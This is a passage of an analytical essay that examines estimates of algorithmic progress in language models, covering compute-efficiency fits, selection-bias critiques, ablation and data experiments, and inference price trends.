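where k is the amount of capability gained per log point of effective compute. Rearranging gives

algorithmic growth = capability growth / k − compute growth

Now suppose that compute grows by 1.41 log points per year, or 4.1×, and that a researcher observes capability growing by 2.4. The researcher knows both numbers exactly and is unsure only about k:

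| k | Algorithmic growth (log points per year) | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.59 | 4.9× | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 2.7× | 8.4 |
| 1.2 | 0.59 | 1.8× | 14.1 |

A 20% error in k would move the halving time from 8 months to either 5 or 14, the full range of the interval in the preprint's abstract. If k were 1.7, compute would explain all of the progress, with no contribution from algorithms. The result is this sensitive because it is the difference between two large numbers, and k affects only one of them.

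An error of 20% would be small by the standards of this field. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates models' scores on a knowledge and reasoning test to their training compute. In a version that lets the effect of compute vary over time, the slope for the first period, which corresponds to k, is 0.642 with a standard error of 0.252, or about 40% of the estimate.

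### Whitfill's critique

More data would reduce random error in k, but not an error that always goes in the same direction. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the estimate may well have this second kind of error. The formula of Ho and colleagues assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods on any given date. Whitfill finds this hard to believe, since it would mean that no company had better algorithms than a university group in 2025. A laboratory also knows something about its own methods, for example from small experiments, when it decides how large a model to train, so model size and the quality of methods are likely to be related.

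The direction of the error depends on the direction of that relationship. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, their models do well for both reasons. The formula includes data but not the quality of the methods, so we attribute too much of the improvement to data. Like choosing too large a value of k in the example above, this makes algorithmic progress look slower than it was. Whitfill's critique is easy to misread on this point. Progress looks too fast only if better methods go with less data or compute.

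Both patterns are plausible. A company that is good at preparing large datasets is probably good at other engineering too. But a company with much better methods may beat its rivals with a modest model, and then it has less reason to pay for a huge one. Whitfill does not claim to know which effect is stronger.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran a simulation using the dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data and a preset true rate of progress of 0.45 log points per year, a halving time of 18 months. When better methods went with larger datasets, at a correlation of 0.5, the usual analysis gave a rate of 0.165, or 50 months. When better methods went with smaller datasets, at a correlation of −0.5, it gave 0.93, or 9 months, which is close to the familiar estimate of 8 months. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume,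 and Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously.

### Could progress be nine times slower?

The most serious problem Whitfill's note raises is the estimate of β, which describes how quickly error falls as the training text grows. Researchers have also measured β in experiments that vary the amount of text and keep the methods fixed, so differences between laboratories cannot distort it. Those experiments give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is b/β, so a value of β that is nine times too small makes the rate nine times too large.

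This applies to the rate in log points. A rate of 3× per year is 1.10 log points, and a ninth of that is 0.12, or about 1.13× per year, so the halving time goes from 8 months to 6 years. Dividing the 3 by nine would give 0.33×, which would mean that efficiency was falling.

Whitfill presents this as a first-pass argument and says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Another problem is that the division raises β but leaves b unchanged. Together they have to account for the same observed fall in error, so a larger β leaves less for b to explain. In the NeurIPS fit, better methods shrink the text part of the error by 0.038 log points per year, and each log point of growth in the datasets shrinks it by a further 0.030. Suppose that datasets grew by only 0.15 log points per year, a tenth of the growth in training compute that Ho and colleagues cite for 2014 to 2023. The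 total fall is then about 0.043 log points per year. With a β of 0.37, dataset growth alone would have produced a fall of 0.056, so methods would have to have become worse.

Hardly anyone believes that, so the two values of β probably do not describe the same thing. The error floor, E, may explain the difference. The experimental value describes how fast the error above the floor shrinks, while Ho and colleagues' main formula has no floor. Fitting a formula without a floor to a curve that flattens out towards one gives a very gradual decline. However, Ho and colleagues tried adding a floor and got almost the same β, although they could not estimate the floor well. They favour the explanation that about 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, a range in which scaling laws with quite different exponents have similar slopes.

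The ninefold figure is therefore a poor estimate of the true rate. The simulation is a better reason to doubt the 8-month estimate, because it uses the real dates and dataset sizes, and even a moderate correlation produces a large error.

### Ho's response

Writing for Epoch AI in 2026, Ho accepted that the assumption of equal methods across laboratories is "clearly false" and called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho also said that Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code. Fixing it did not change the numbers much, so the dispute is about the method.

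Ho still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, because different approaches all allow for such fast rates, the rates fit with figures for image recognition and with Amodei's guess, and individual comparisons of newer models point the same way. This evidence is weaker than it seems. Whitfill notes that the same problem affects almost every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from models that laboratories chose to build, and most of Ho's evidence is of that kind. Hernandez and Brown avoided this by training the models themselves, but they measured progress on images and found a rate of only 1.68× per year.

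Whitfill suggests two ways to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. Researchers can run experiments in which they set both themselves, or look for something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods.

A later paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), partly follows the first suggestion. It uses the same equation as the example with k, but estimates k from families of models that share their methods and differ mainly in size. Llama 3.1, for instance, comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same text. Comparing models within a family shows the effect of compute when methods stay the same. The paper measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with a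 50% success rate.

Two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, give a k of about 0.454. Combining this with the growth in compute and in time horizons gives algorithmic progress of 1.265 log points per year, or about 3.5×, which is a halving time of 6.6 months (95% interval 2.3 to 12.5). Even the slow end of this interval, 1.9× per year, is much faster than the 1.13× that the ninefold correction would imply.

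The critique's author has since helped produce a rate close to the one the critique questioned. This does not show that the original estimate was right, because time horizons include gains from post-training, which perplexity on Wikipedia text does not capture. The estimate of k also depends on only two model families, and Whitfill and colleagues warn that it may not hold for other models. Within those families, the benefit of extra compute seemed to level off somewhat for the largest models. If k is lower at the scale of today's leading models, the same equation would give a faster rate of algorithmic progress.

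## Compare the estimate with controlled experiments

The fit by Ho and colleagues implies that better methods had made training about 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. If that is right, people invented those improvements and most of them are public, so researchers can check the total. They can train models with old and new methods side by side, measure how much compute each improvement saves, and see whether the savings multiply to 22,000×. Whitfill's objection, that the quality of a laboratory's methods may be related to the size of the models it builds, does not apply here because the researchers choose both the method and the amount of compute.

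Controlled experiments should measure the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 10¹⁷ FLOP to reach a certain error and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁶, the gain is 5×.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attempts this check directly. Hans Gundlach, who also led the price study, and colleagues, mostly at MIT, released it in 2025 and revised it in November 2026. The revision changed several of the main numbers, but much of the discussion of the paper still uses the old ones.

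### Remove one improvement at a time

The team started with a small modern Transformer, replaced one component with an older equivalent, and trained the model again until it reached the same error. Machine-learning researchers call this an ablation. The team tested five kinds of component:

- the activation function, a simple mathematical step inside each layer
- positional encoding, which marks where each token stands in the text
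- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range
- the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments shrink during training
- the optimizer, the rule for calculating those adjustments

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two. Normalization and the optimizer mattered most, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

The team also tested the LSTM (long short-term memory), a standard design for language before the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory, while a Transformer compares tokens with one another directly. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7× saving for all the changes from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. When the team tested the changes together, the saving was 7.9×.

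Improvements can overlap. For example, if two of them fix the same instability, the second adds little to the first. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), which relies on the first version of the paper, reports that the changes to the Transformer since 2017 would have saved 3.5× if their gains multiplied, but together they saved only 1.3×. A shortfall of that size would explain almost all of the difference between 21.7× and 7.9×. Multiplying the items in any list of compute multipliers, such as the one Amodei describes, is likewise safe only if the laboratory measured each new improvement with the earlier ones already in place.

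Three improvements were too hard to test cleanly, so the team used published estimates. These are 2× for mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token; 1.68× for better tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens; and at most 3× for better training data. The team considers the last two figures highly uncertain and leaves them out of its totals. Even multiplying all three by the measured 7.9× gives only about 80×, and 22,000× is about 280 times as large.

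### A gap that widens with compute

The 7.9× comes from very small models, and the Transformer's advantage grows as models get larger. To measure this, the team trained both designs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for Transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. They subtracted 1.9 from each model's loss, as the part that no model could remove, and fitted a power law to the best results:

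remaining error = k / C^a

where C is training compute and *a* sets how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Solving for C, a remaining error of ℓ costs (k/ℓ)^(1/a). The LSTM's cost divided by the Transformer's is therefore proportional to

(1/ℓ)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) = (1/ℓ)^4.2

The gain grows as the target error falls. At a remaining error of 3.4, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at 2.5 it needs 29 times as much. The formula predicts that the gain will grow by a factor of (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6, and the reported gain grows by a factor of 3.7. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

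Extending the two curves to the compute levels of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77×. The team compares this with 60× from Ho and colleagues and 20× to 50× from another group. However, the March 2024 preprint by Ho and colleagues gives only 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, so how well their work supports the 77× estimate depends on which version is used.

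The other tested changes had little effect on how quickly models improved with compute. A "retro" Transformer, with the newer component changes undone, improved at nearly the same rate as the modern one. So did a Transformer trained with SGD, an older optimizer, instead of the now standard Adam.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting the rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models rather than on more text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. People call this newer rule "Chinchilla" after the model that DeepMind trained with it. For 10²² FLOP, the formulas that Gundlach's team uses give a model with about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens of text under Kaplan's rule, and about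 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens under Chinchilla.

Kaplan's rule worked well at the scales where it was tested, so the correction saves little there. The team's formula gives a gain of 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and 7.3× at 10²³. These gains come from a calculation that assumes developers followed Kaplan's rule and then switched to the corrected one. The team notes that for many models, nobody outside the company knows which rule it used.

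### From 7.9× to 3,360×

The team then extended these gains to about 10²² FLOP, its figure for leading models in 2023, and multiplied them:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

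The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total in logarithms. The remaining 2.6× covers every other improvement that the team counted.

As a plain ratio, 3,360× is 15% of 22,000×, but on a log scale, which suits gains that multiply, it is 81%. Ho and colleagues' halving time of 8 months produces 22,000× in about nine and a half years. A total of 3,360× over the same period implies a halving time of 9.9 months, or 11.3 months if the gain is spread over all eleven years from 2012 to 2023. Both halving times are well inside the fit's 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

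The match is less impressive than it looks because the 3,360× is unstable. In the first version of the paper, the total was 6,930×, because the switch from LSTMs to Transformers contributed 725× instead of 352×. The other gains, from Chinchilla and everything else, were the same. A tiny change in an exponent can cause a difference this large. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, extrapolating over five orders of magnitude would give the Transformer half as large an advantage. The paper's sensitivity checks give totals from 485× to 35,860×. That range includes the 22,000×, but the low end would leave a factor of 45 unexplained.

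The total could therefore easily change again. The finding that much of the gain depends on scale is more reliable, because it requires only that the LSTM's curve be less steep than the Transformer's. The experiments show that difference directly, at least for small models.

### The rate depends on the old method

When an algorithm's advantage grows with scale, a halving time can reflect the growth of models as well as new inventions. Byrnes gives a simple case in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose that everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018, nobody invents anything afterwards, and models keep growing until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a method like Ho and colleagues' records another 10× of algorithmic progress, or about 39% per year. That extra gain comes entirely from using the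 same algorithms at a larger scale.

Something like this may have happened, because the compute used for notable models grew by about 4.1× per year. Ho and colleagues considered this possibility by trying three formulas that allowed for different kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that change over time. These did about as well as their preferred formula, so they could not tell from the historical data whether the curve had moved, tilted or both.

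Gundlach's team works through an example that makes the problem plain. Take a series of Transformers with mixture-of-experts, all built in the same way and differing only in that each year's model uses more compute. Measured against an LSTM, the gain grows by about 63% per year. Measured against dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, the gain is a constant 2×. Starting from the 3,360× for 2023, the record would look like this:

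| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3,360× | 2× |
| 2024 | 5,480× | 2× |
| 2025 | 8,930× | 2× |
| 2026 | 14,600× | 2× |
| Growth per year | 63% | 0% |
| Halving time | 17 months | none |

Both columns describe the same models, and both are correct. The LSTM column shows how much compute would be needed today to match these models with the methods of 2012. This figure has little practical interest because nobody plans to train a giant LSTM. A developer who already uses Transformers saves no extra compute from one year to the next. The record sheet for any training estimate should therefore also include the reference algorithm and the amount of compute at which the researcher compared it with the new one.

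The zero in the right-hand column depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives the same benefit at every scale, which may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies that found the benefit grows with compute, although their estimates of its size differ widely, at 7× for 10²² FLOP in one and 20× for 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If the benefit does grow, the gain over a dense Transformer grows too, which adds to the scale-dependent share of the total.

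Forethought also calculates how much progress there would have been with a fixed amount of compute. From 2017 to 2025, the first version of the paper implies a gain of 21,400× along the path that leading models took, or a halving time of about 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain is 155× and the halving time is about 13 months. Most of that gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The 155× figure is rough, since the first version of the paper gives only 20× for algorithmic progress at the same compute. On either figure, a university group with a small budget gained far less from new algorithms over this period than a leading company did.

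### How far the small experiments reach

The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team ran every experiment on eight Nvidia V100 chips. The training runs used at most around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so we would have to extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude to reach the scale of 2023. A power law that holds for small models may not hold over that whole range.

The quality of the LSTM baseline matters just as much, because poorly tuned LSTMs would make the Transformer's advantage look too large. The team tuned the learning rate equally for all the designs. It also switched off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, after finding that doing so lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But developers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs. The team admits that better settings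 might narrow the gap or even change the exponents. Similarly, researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

The paper also leaves out a good deal by design. It contains no experiments on training data, and its coverage ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and before newer techniques such as the Muon optimizer. Because it counts FLOP, it doesn't capture the benefit of inventions such as FlashAttention, which makes the same operations run faster, or of methods that keep a large training run from failing halfway. A technique that reduces compute only slightly in an ablation may still be important, because some techniques make large models possible.

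Anson Ho, the first author of the study that these experiments test, partly accepts the result. Writing for Epoch AI about the first version, he said the experiments lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence as an explanation for fast measured progress. He finds the idea intuitive because earlier work had suggested that some designs scale better than others. On this view, most existing estimates misled readers into mistaking growing gains from a few old inventions for a steady supply of new ones.

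He has reservations about the strength of the evidence, which comes from one paper and relies on what he calls "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The size of the scale-dependent effect might also depend on the scale at which one measures it. The paper's rate of 2.23× per year was well below his guess of 10×, but his guess includes post-training and the paper's rate doesn't. He would like to see the experiment repeated with more compute, and with data and post-training included.

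Ho also notes that models became more capable in the year before he wrote, although training compute hardly grew. Scale dependence explains this poorly, and he thinks better data is a more likely reason.

### Separate better text from better recipes

An experiment from September 2026 tested the role of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked one public collection of text and one public training recipe (the model design, optimizer and other settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The collections range from OpenWebText, a copy of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the whole web. The researchers then trained models on old and new text with both old and new recipes, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.

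Perplexity would not give a fair comparison, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. The researchers instead used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks that consist mostly of multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP they found the following gains between 2019 and 2025:

| What changed | Total gain | Annual factor | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0× | 1.51× | 20 |
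| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× | 39 |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× | 18 |

The saving from better text was more than three times the saving from better recipes. The combined gain was 15×, again much smaller than the 44× product of the separate gains. The researchers nevertheless describe the effects of text and recipe as mostly independent, because adding the two effects together explains 88% of the variation in scores. Both findings can be true, since the first is about compute and the second is about scores. A model that needed 44 times less compute would also be very small, and very small models may score too close to chance on such tests for the whole saving to appear.

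A rate of 1.57× per year is about half of the 3× that people usually quote from Ho and colleagues. The researchers give several reasons for the difference:

- Some improvements help only at larger scales or with longer documents, which the experiment did not reach.
- It held the tokenizer fixed, and it gave no credit for making trained models cheaper to run.
- The result depends on which recipe and which text represent each year, and another choice could change it a good deal.
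- A test of coding or mathematics would probably reward different data from the easy questions in OLMES.

They also tuned only a limited number of settings, so they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars indicate.

The experiment's design suggests another reason, possibly the most important one. GPT-2 is already a Transformer, so the comparison starts after the switch from LSTMs. The researchers also searched for the best balance of model size and text for every combination, which removes any gain from the Chinchilla correction. The experiment therefore excludes both of the changes that together account for 88% of the gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The remaining gain, from the recipes, is 3.7× in six years. That is close to the 2.6× that Gundlach's team found for everything else, and it fits Byrnes's estimate of less than 10×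 since 2018. The results from three different approaches, one of them only an informed guess, all indicate that Transformer recipes improved slowly after the Transformer was introduced.

The 12.0× for data should not be used to explain the gap between 3,360× and 22,000×. Ho and colleagues measured perplexity on fixed collections of text, while the 12.0× refers to scores on knowledge and reasoning questions, where better data helps much more. The missing factor of 6.5 could come from data, tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in either total.

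### The case for data

Before this experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. In the article for Epoch AI, Ho calls Millidge's argument for this position the best he knows. Early language models learned from lightly filtered web pages. Developers now filter and rewrite their text, add large amounts of synthetic data generated by other models, and choose all of it to suit the tasks they want a model to do well. They also pay a great deal for data. Surge AI, which supplies human-written training data, reported revenue of over $1 billion.

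Llama 2 (2023) and Qwen3 (2025) have similar designs and training methods, but Qwen3 scores far higher on benchmarks, and Millidge credits this almost entirely to its training data. The comparison is suggestive but not controlled, because Qwen3's dataset is larger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. The experiment with recipes and text avoids this problem by comparing the combinations at equal compute.

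Ho makes a similar comparison between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart. At his best guess of 10× per year, the newer model should be about a million times more efficient. The two designs don't differ enough to make this believable, so he looks to data for much of the explanation. But he isn't convinced that data explains enough of the gain. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast progress.

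Part of the apparent gain from data may also be preparation for the benchmark, which Millidge compares to raising a child to pass one particular exam. A model trained on thousands of questions like those in a benchmark will reach a given score with less compute, but won't necessarily be more capable at anything else. On the benchmark, this looks the same as a real improvement in efficiency. Whether it should count depends on what the halving time is for. The difference matters little to a company that needs a model for exactly those tasks, but a great deal to a forecaster who uses the score as a sign of general ability.

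### Do the gains from better text last?

The recipe-and-text experiment stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the largest training runs use tens of millions of times more. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the advantage of carefully selected text may shrink. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on each version until the results stopped improving or they reached their computing limit.

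The unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on the unfiltered text than on most of the filtered versions, but models with 330 million parameters or more did so after enough training. Larger models even benefited from extra web pages whose words the team had shuffled into random order. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a large network, unlike a small one, has room to process bad text in separate parts of itself, where it doesn't interfere with what the network learns from good text.

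This does not make the 12.0× obsolete for today's models. Mohri and colleagues repeated a simpler comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens. They predict from it that, for an archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake text selected by one standard filter at about 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest pretraining run they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also cites some evidence from intermediate scales. In a large comparison of text collections at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, most common collections were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency, while the creators of the best one claimed a gain of 10×. Selected text therefore still saved a lot of compute at up to a thousand times the scale of the recipe-and-text experiment.

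None of these experiments tested synthetic data, which Ho considers the strongest part of Millidge's argument. Mohri and colleagues expect its effect to depend on why poor text helps large models. If such text contains useful information, adding synthetic data may only raise the amount of compute at which filtering stops helping. If poor text helps mainly by keeping a model from memorizing a small dataset, good synthetic text could prevent this better, and filtering might keep its advantage at any scale.

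## Check an estimate based on the price of running models

Companies rarely publish how much computation their models use to answer a question, so outsiders cannot measure the efficiency of inference directly. Gundlach and colleagues used prices instead. If many companies compete to run the same model, its price should stay close to the cost of running it, so a falling price indicates a falling cost. They attribute the part of the fall that cheaper hardware doesn't explain to algorithmic progress. Their estimate of that progress, about 3× per year, depends on each of these steps.

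### From archived prices to 3.22×

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists what providers charge per token, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of its pages. The team used these copies to collect the lowest prices for each model between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI publishes the number of tokens that many models used on three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics exam, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks. Multiplying tokens by prices gives the cost of running a test. For example, a model that reads 200,000 tokens at $1 per million and writes a million tokens at $4 per million costs $4.20 to run. The cost of a test is a better measure than the price per token, because a reasoning model with a low price per token can still cost a lot if it writes at length.

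The team then fitted this formula to each benchmark:

ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where *t* is the date in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)). The logit stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75.

The estimate depends on β₂, the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. For open-weight models in the Pareto sample, the published result for GPQA Diamond is equivalent to a β₂ of about −1.53, so the price fell by a factor of e^1.53, or 4.60×, per year. The team multiplied this by 0.7 to remove hardware gains, which leaves 3.22×, a halving time of 7.1 months. The mock AIME gives 3.28×. The "around 3×" in the abstract is based on these two results.

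The 90% interval for the 3.22× estimate runs from 1.54× to 6.75×, or halving times of 19 months to 4.4 months. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several prices for the same model are not independent evidence. When a provider changed a model's price, the team counted the new price as another data point, so the 138 points for GPQA Diamond come from only 93 models. The team also left out price increases, because these mostly happened when cheap providers stopped offering an old model. That reason is sensible, but keeping price cuts while leaving out increases tends to make the decline look faster.

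### Which models count

The choice of models affects the result more than anything else. These are the annual factors after the hardware adjustment, with 90% intervals:

| Sample | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, Pareto sample | 3.22× (1.54 to 6.75) | 3.28× (1.36 to 7.89) |
| Open-weight, every model | 0.85× (0.42 to 1.70) | 1.86× (0.96 to 3.61) |
| All licences, Pareto sample | 3.72× (1.71 to 8.07) | 8.17× (3.68 to 18.1) |
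| All licences, every model | 2.64× (1.46 to 4.77) | 4.89× (2.58 to 9.27) |

An annual factor below 1 means the price went up. Without the Pareto restriction, the 3.22× becomes 0.85×, with an interval that includes both a moderate fall and a steep rise, so there is no measurable decline. The paper describes the effect of including every model as "almost a factor of 2", which is fair for most rows, but the factor here is 3.8. SWE-bench Verified cannot settle the matter because it has only 21 data points, almost all from closed models, and even its Pareto sample gives an interval of 0.48× to 22.5×.

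Gundlach and colleagues defend the Pareto sample on economic grounds. A customer who cares about cost will usually choose the cheapest model that is good enough, so models that are both worse and more expensive than an earlier one are weak evidence of what a given score costs. Developers may have built these models for other purposes, such as speed or skills that the benchmark does not test. On this view, including them adds noise from those other purposes and doesn't reveal slower progress.

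This is a good argument for a buyer, but the restriction can create a price decline by itself. Suppose 20 models with identical scores go on sale during a year, each at a price drawn at random (on a log scale) between $1 and $10, and nobody improves anything. The first model will typically cost about $3.20, and by the end of the year the lowest price will typically be about $1.10. A Pareto sample keeps only the models that set new lows, so it would show a nearly threefold fall. The buyer can pay less, but only because there are more models to choose from. It is hard to know how much of the 3.22× comes from this effect.

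Newer models often write more tokens per question, which could explain why the cost of a whole test did not decline among all open-weight models. The extra tokens could cancel the savings from a lower price per token. In an earlier LessWrong post, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues ran a similar regression on open-weight models with middling scores on another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and found that the price per token fell by 3× to 4× per year without any Pareto restriction. They also found that the trend among all models was much smaller than the trend in record-low prices, and wrote, "We do not quite know why this is the case".

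The restriction to open-weight models is easier to justify. Anyone with the hardware can sell access to such a model, so no provider can charge much more than its costs for long. A closed model has one owner, whose price cuts may only reflect a smaller profit margin. The team therefore attributes the gap between the closed and open trends to competition, but at least part of it probably comes from differences between the models, or from chance. Before the hardware adjustment, the Pareto decline for all licences is 1.15 times the open-weight one on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 times on the mock AIME. Shrinking margins should affect both tests about equally, because providers charge the same price per token whether a customer asks about chemistry or algebra.

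### One average for very different rates

The regression assumes that prices fall at the same rate at every score. When the team divided GPQA Diamond into score bands and followed the cheapest models in each, the raw price fell by 31× per year in the highest band (a halving time of 2.4 months) and by only 1.7× in the lowest (15.7 months). The team could not get a good fit in the band from 40% to 60% because of a sudden drop among closed models.

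Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of strong models may use distillation or mixture-of-experts designs more. Whatever the reason, the pooled rate may not describe any particular level of performance well. The highest band is more useful for estimating how soon today's best results will become cheap, and the lowest is more useful for budgeting routine work.

In the same data, however, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by 3× to 18× per year, because the leading models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference.

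### Redo the hardware adjustment

To remove hardware gains, the team used Robi Rahman's analysis for Epoch AI, *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year* (2024). The appendix to the team's paper describes this improvement as a 30% yearly fall in cost, and its tables multiply every rate by 0.7. But if a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation, the same computation costs 1/1.3, or 77%, of what it did, a fall of 23%. For the cost to fall by 30%, performance per dollar would have to rise by 43%.

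Correcting the adjustment makes little difference. It raises the headline rate from 3.22× to 3.54× and shortens the halving time by about half a month. For the full set of open-weight models, it raises the rate from 0.85× to 0.93×, which is still no decline.

The choice of hardware trend could matter more. In a later analysis of AI chip sales, Epoch AI estimated that performance per dollar grew by 49% per year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The growth was uneven. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Most of the price data come from the faster period. Starting from the raw decline of 4.60× for open-weight Pareto models on GPQA Diamond, the alternatives are:

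| Yearly hardware gain | What remains | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.30×, from Rahman's title | 3.54× | 6.6 |
| 1.43×, as in the paper | 3.22× | 7.1 |
| 1.49×, average for 2023 to 2025 | 3.09× | 7.4 |
| 2×, chips sold after mid-2024 | 2.30× | 10.0 |

The last row probably overcorrects for better hardware. It relies on peak speeds from specification sheets and describes newly sold chips, while providers also run models on chips they bought years earlier. It still gives a rough idea of how much of the trend better hardware could explain.

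Gundlach and colleagues avoided the adjustment in their LessWrong post by comparing the current prices of old and new models. Every model then runs on current hardware, so differences in price should reflect the models and the software. The regressions gave 3× to 4× per year for open-weight models, but following record-low prices within score bands gave an average of about 12×. Even without the hardware problem, the choice of method changed the estimate by a factor of three or four.

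### A supporting figure that covers two years

The paper compares its result with an experiment on energy efficiency, which it cites for a gain of 3.1× from 2023 to 2025 after controlling for hardware. That gain covers two years, whereas the paper's own, almost identical number is for one year. A gain of 3.1× over two years is 1.76× per year, a halving time of 14.7 months. Gundlach and colleagues seem to use the yearly figure in their conclusion, where they say that the 1.7× for the weakest models is close to the experiment's result.

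*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested models that can run on a local machine, such as a desktop computer. It measured accuracy per watt, which is the share of questions a model answered successfully divided by the power the chip drew. It compared Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia workstation card for 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max for 2025. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3×, which the paper split into 3.1× from better models and 1.7× from better hardware.

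The success rate rose from 23.2% to 71.3%, a factor of 3.1. Dividing each success rate by its accuracy per watt gives the average power, which fell from about 293 watts to about 171, a factor of 1.7. The factor of 3.1 is a rise in accuracy, so it would be the same even if the newer model used ten times as much computation.

Estimating a halving time requires the opposite comparison, which holds performance fixed and measures how the resource changes. Matching GPT-OSS-120B with 2023 methods might have taken far more than 3.1 times as much energy, or it might have been impossible on a local machine. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts a rate of 3× per year.

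### How distillation lowers prices

The cost of producing a token depends mainly on how many parameters the model uses for it. A developer can therefore lower the price of a given score by reaching it with a smaller model, for example through distillation.

Suppose that one year a model needs 400 billion parameters to reach a certain score. The next year, its developer spends ten times as much on training a stronger model, then uses that model's answers to train a 40-billion-parameter model that reaches the old score. Customers satisfied with that score can now pay roughly a tenth as much, but the developer has found no cheaper way to train a leading model.

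In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes uses this process to explain the price trend of 3× per year. As the largest models improve, their small versions improve too, and keep passing thresholds that once required a big model. If he is right, the price trend does not support Epoch AI's 8-month halving time for training compute, even though the numbers nearly match.

One objection is that distillation could explain a single large drop in costs when companies began to use it widely, but not a threefold fall every year. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described distillation in 2015, and inventing a technique can lower costs only once.

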